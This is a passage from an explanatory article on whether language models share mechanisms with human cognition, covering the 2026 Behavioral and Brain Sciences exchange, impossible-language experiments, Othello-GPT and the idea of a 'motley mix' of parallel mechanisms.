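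Similar problems arise when models predict behaviour. Centaur, a language model trained on choices from hundreds of psychology experiments, predicts people's decisions better than older cognitive models. But Serre and Pavlick note that it sometimes does so without any information about the task, by relying on patterns in people's earlier choices. In another study, models wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that took people longer to solve. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object that this correlation doesn't show a shared way of reasoning (*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, 2026). Hard problems may need more steps under almost any method.

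### The exchange in Behavioral and Brain Sciences

In 2026, researchers debated in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* whether language models can inform theories of human language, as Futrell and Mahowald had argued. In one commentary, Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written, and asked why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also doubted that the contravariance principle applies to language, because language involves several very different problems. Nair and Phillips accepted that models are useful for estimating how difficult a sentence is, but considered this separate from finding out what people compute at each step.

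Futrell and Mahowald replied that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together, which makes language more like vision, where networks and brains do show striking similarities. They also argued that models would be useful even if they did not converge on human mechanisms. By analogy, if dolphins were scientists, they could study a shark's brain to learn which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey.

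Johan Bolhuis and colleagues rejected language models more completely, calling them "useless for linguistics" because they learn probabilities from strings of words, whereas human language builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answered that a system's input doesn't determine what it can represent, since children also learn from a stream of sound. The grammar experiments described earlier support them on this point.

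A model that can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows, is not necessarily unlike people. Some commentators argued that we can learn little about people from such a model, but Futrell and Mahowald cited a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real language. They also pointed to a 2024 study in which every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than English itself.

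Futrell and Mahowald doubt that circuits will give clean answers about which algorithms models learn, partly because a flexible method can find structure that isn't there. The philosopher Raphaël Millière was more optimistic. The Italian experiment on nested sentences suggests a sensible compromise, which is to derive predictions from circuits and test them on people.

### Principled and crude mechanisms side by side

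The convergence argument seems to assume that a system has one mechanism for each task. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models usually have several mechanisms of very different quality that run in parallel and jointly determine the answer. They call this a "motley mix".

They define understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It understands the state of the world if it links concepts into facts and, in some cases, updates them. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as the modular addition network did.

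A model can have these kinds of understanding and still use crude shortcuts. Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, keeps track of the discs in play. When researchers changed this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. But it also uses narrow rules about particular squares and the stage of the game, and it seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end. In other models, components that respond to implausible premises can override a circuit that correctly follows the logic of an argument.

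People also run competing processes in parallel. In the Stroop task, they name the colour a word is printed in. They are slower when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading it.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts, but argue that people can override them and tend to look for a few principles that explain many facts. Models seem to have little central control over their mechanisms, so others can outweigh a good one. This contrast is most convincing when a model answers in a single pass. A model that reasons in writing can check its first answer and replace it, which may be closer to what people do. And people often fail to notice that they have used a shortcut.

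If both people and models use a mix of mechanisms, they could share some and differ in others. Haiku's addition, for example, includes a step much like human recall but combines the results differently than people do. Supporters of the convergence argument would then have to argue for each mechanism separately. By their own reasoning, the argument should be weakest for crude mechanisms, because a task usually has many more shortcuts than complete solutions.
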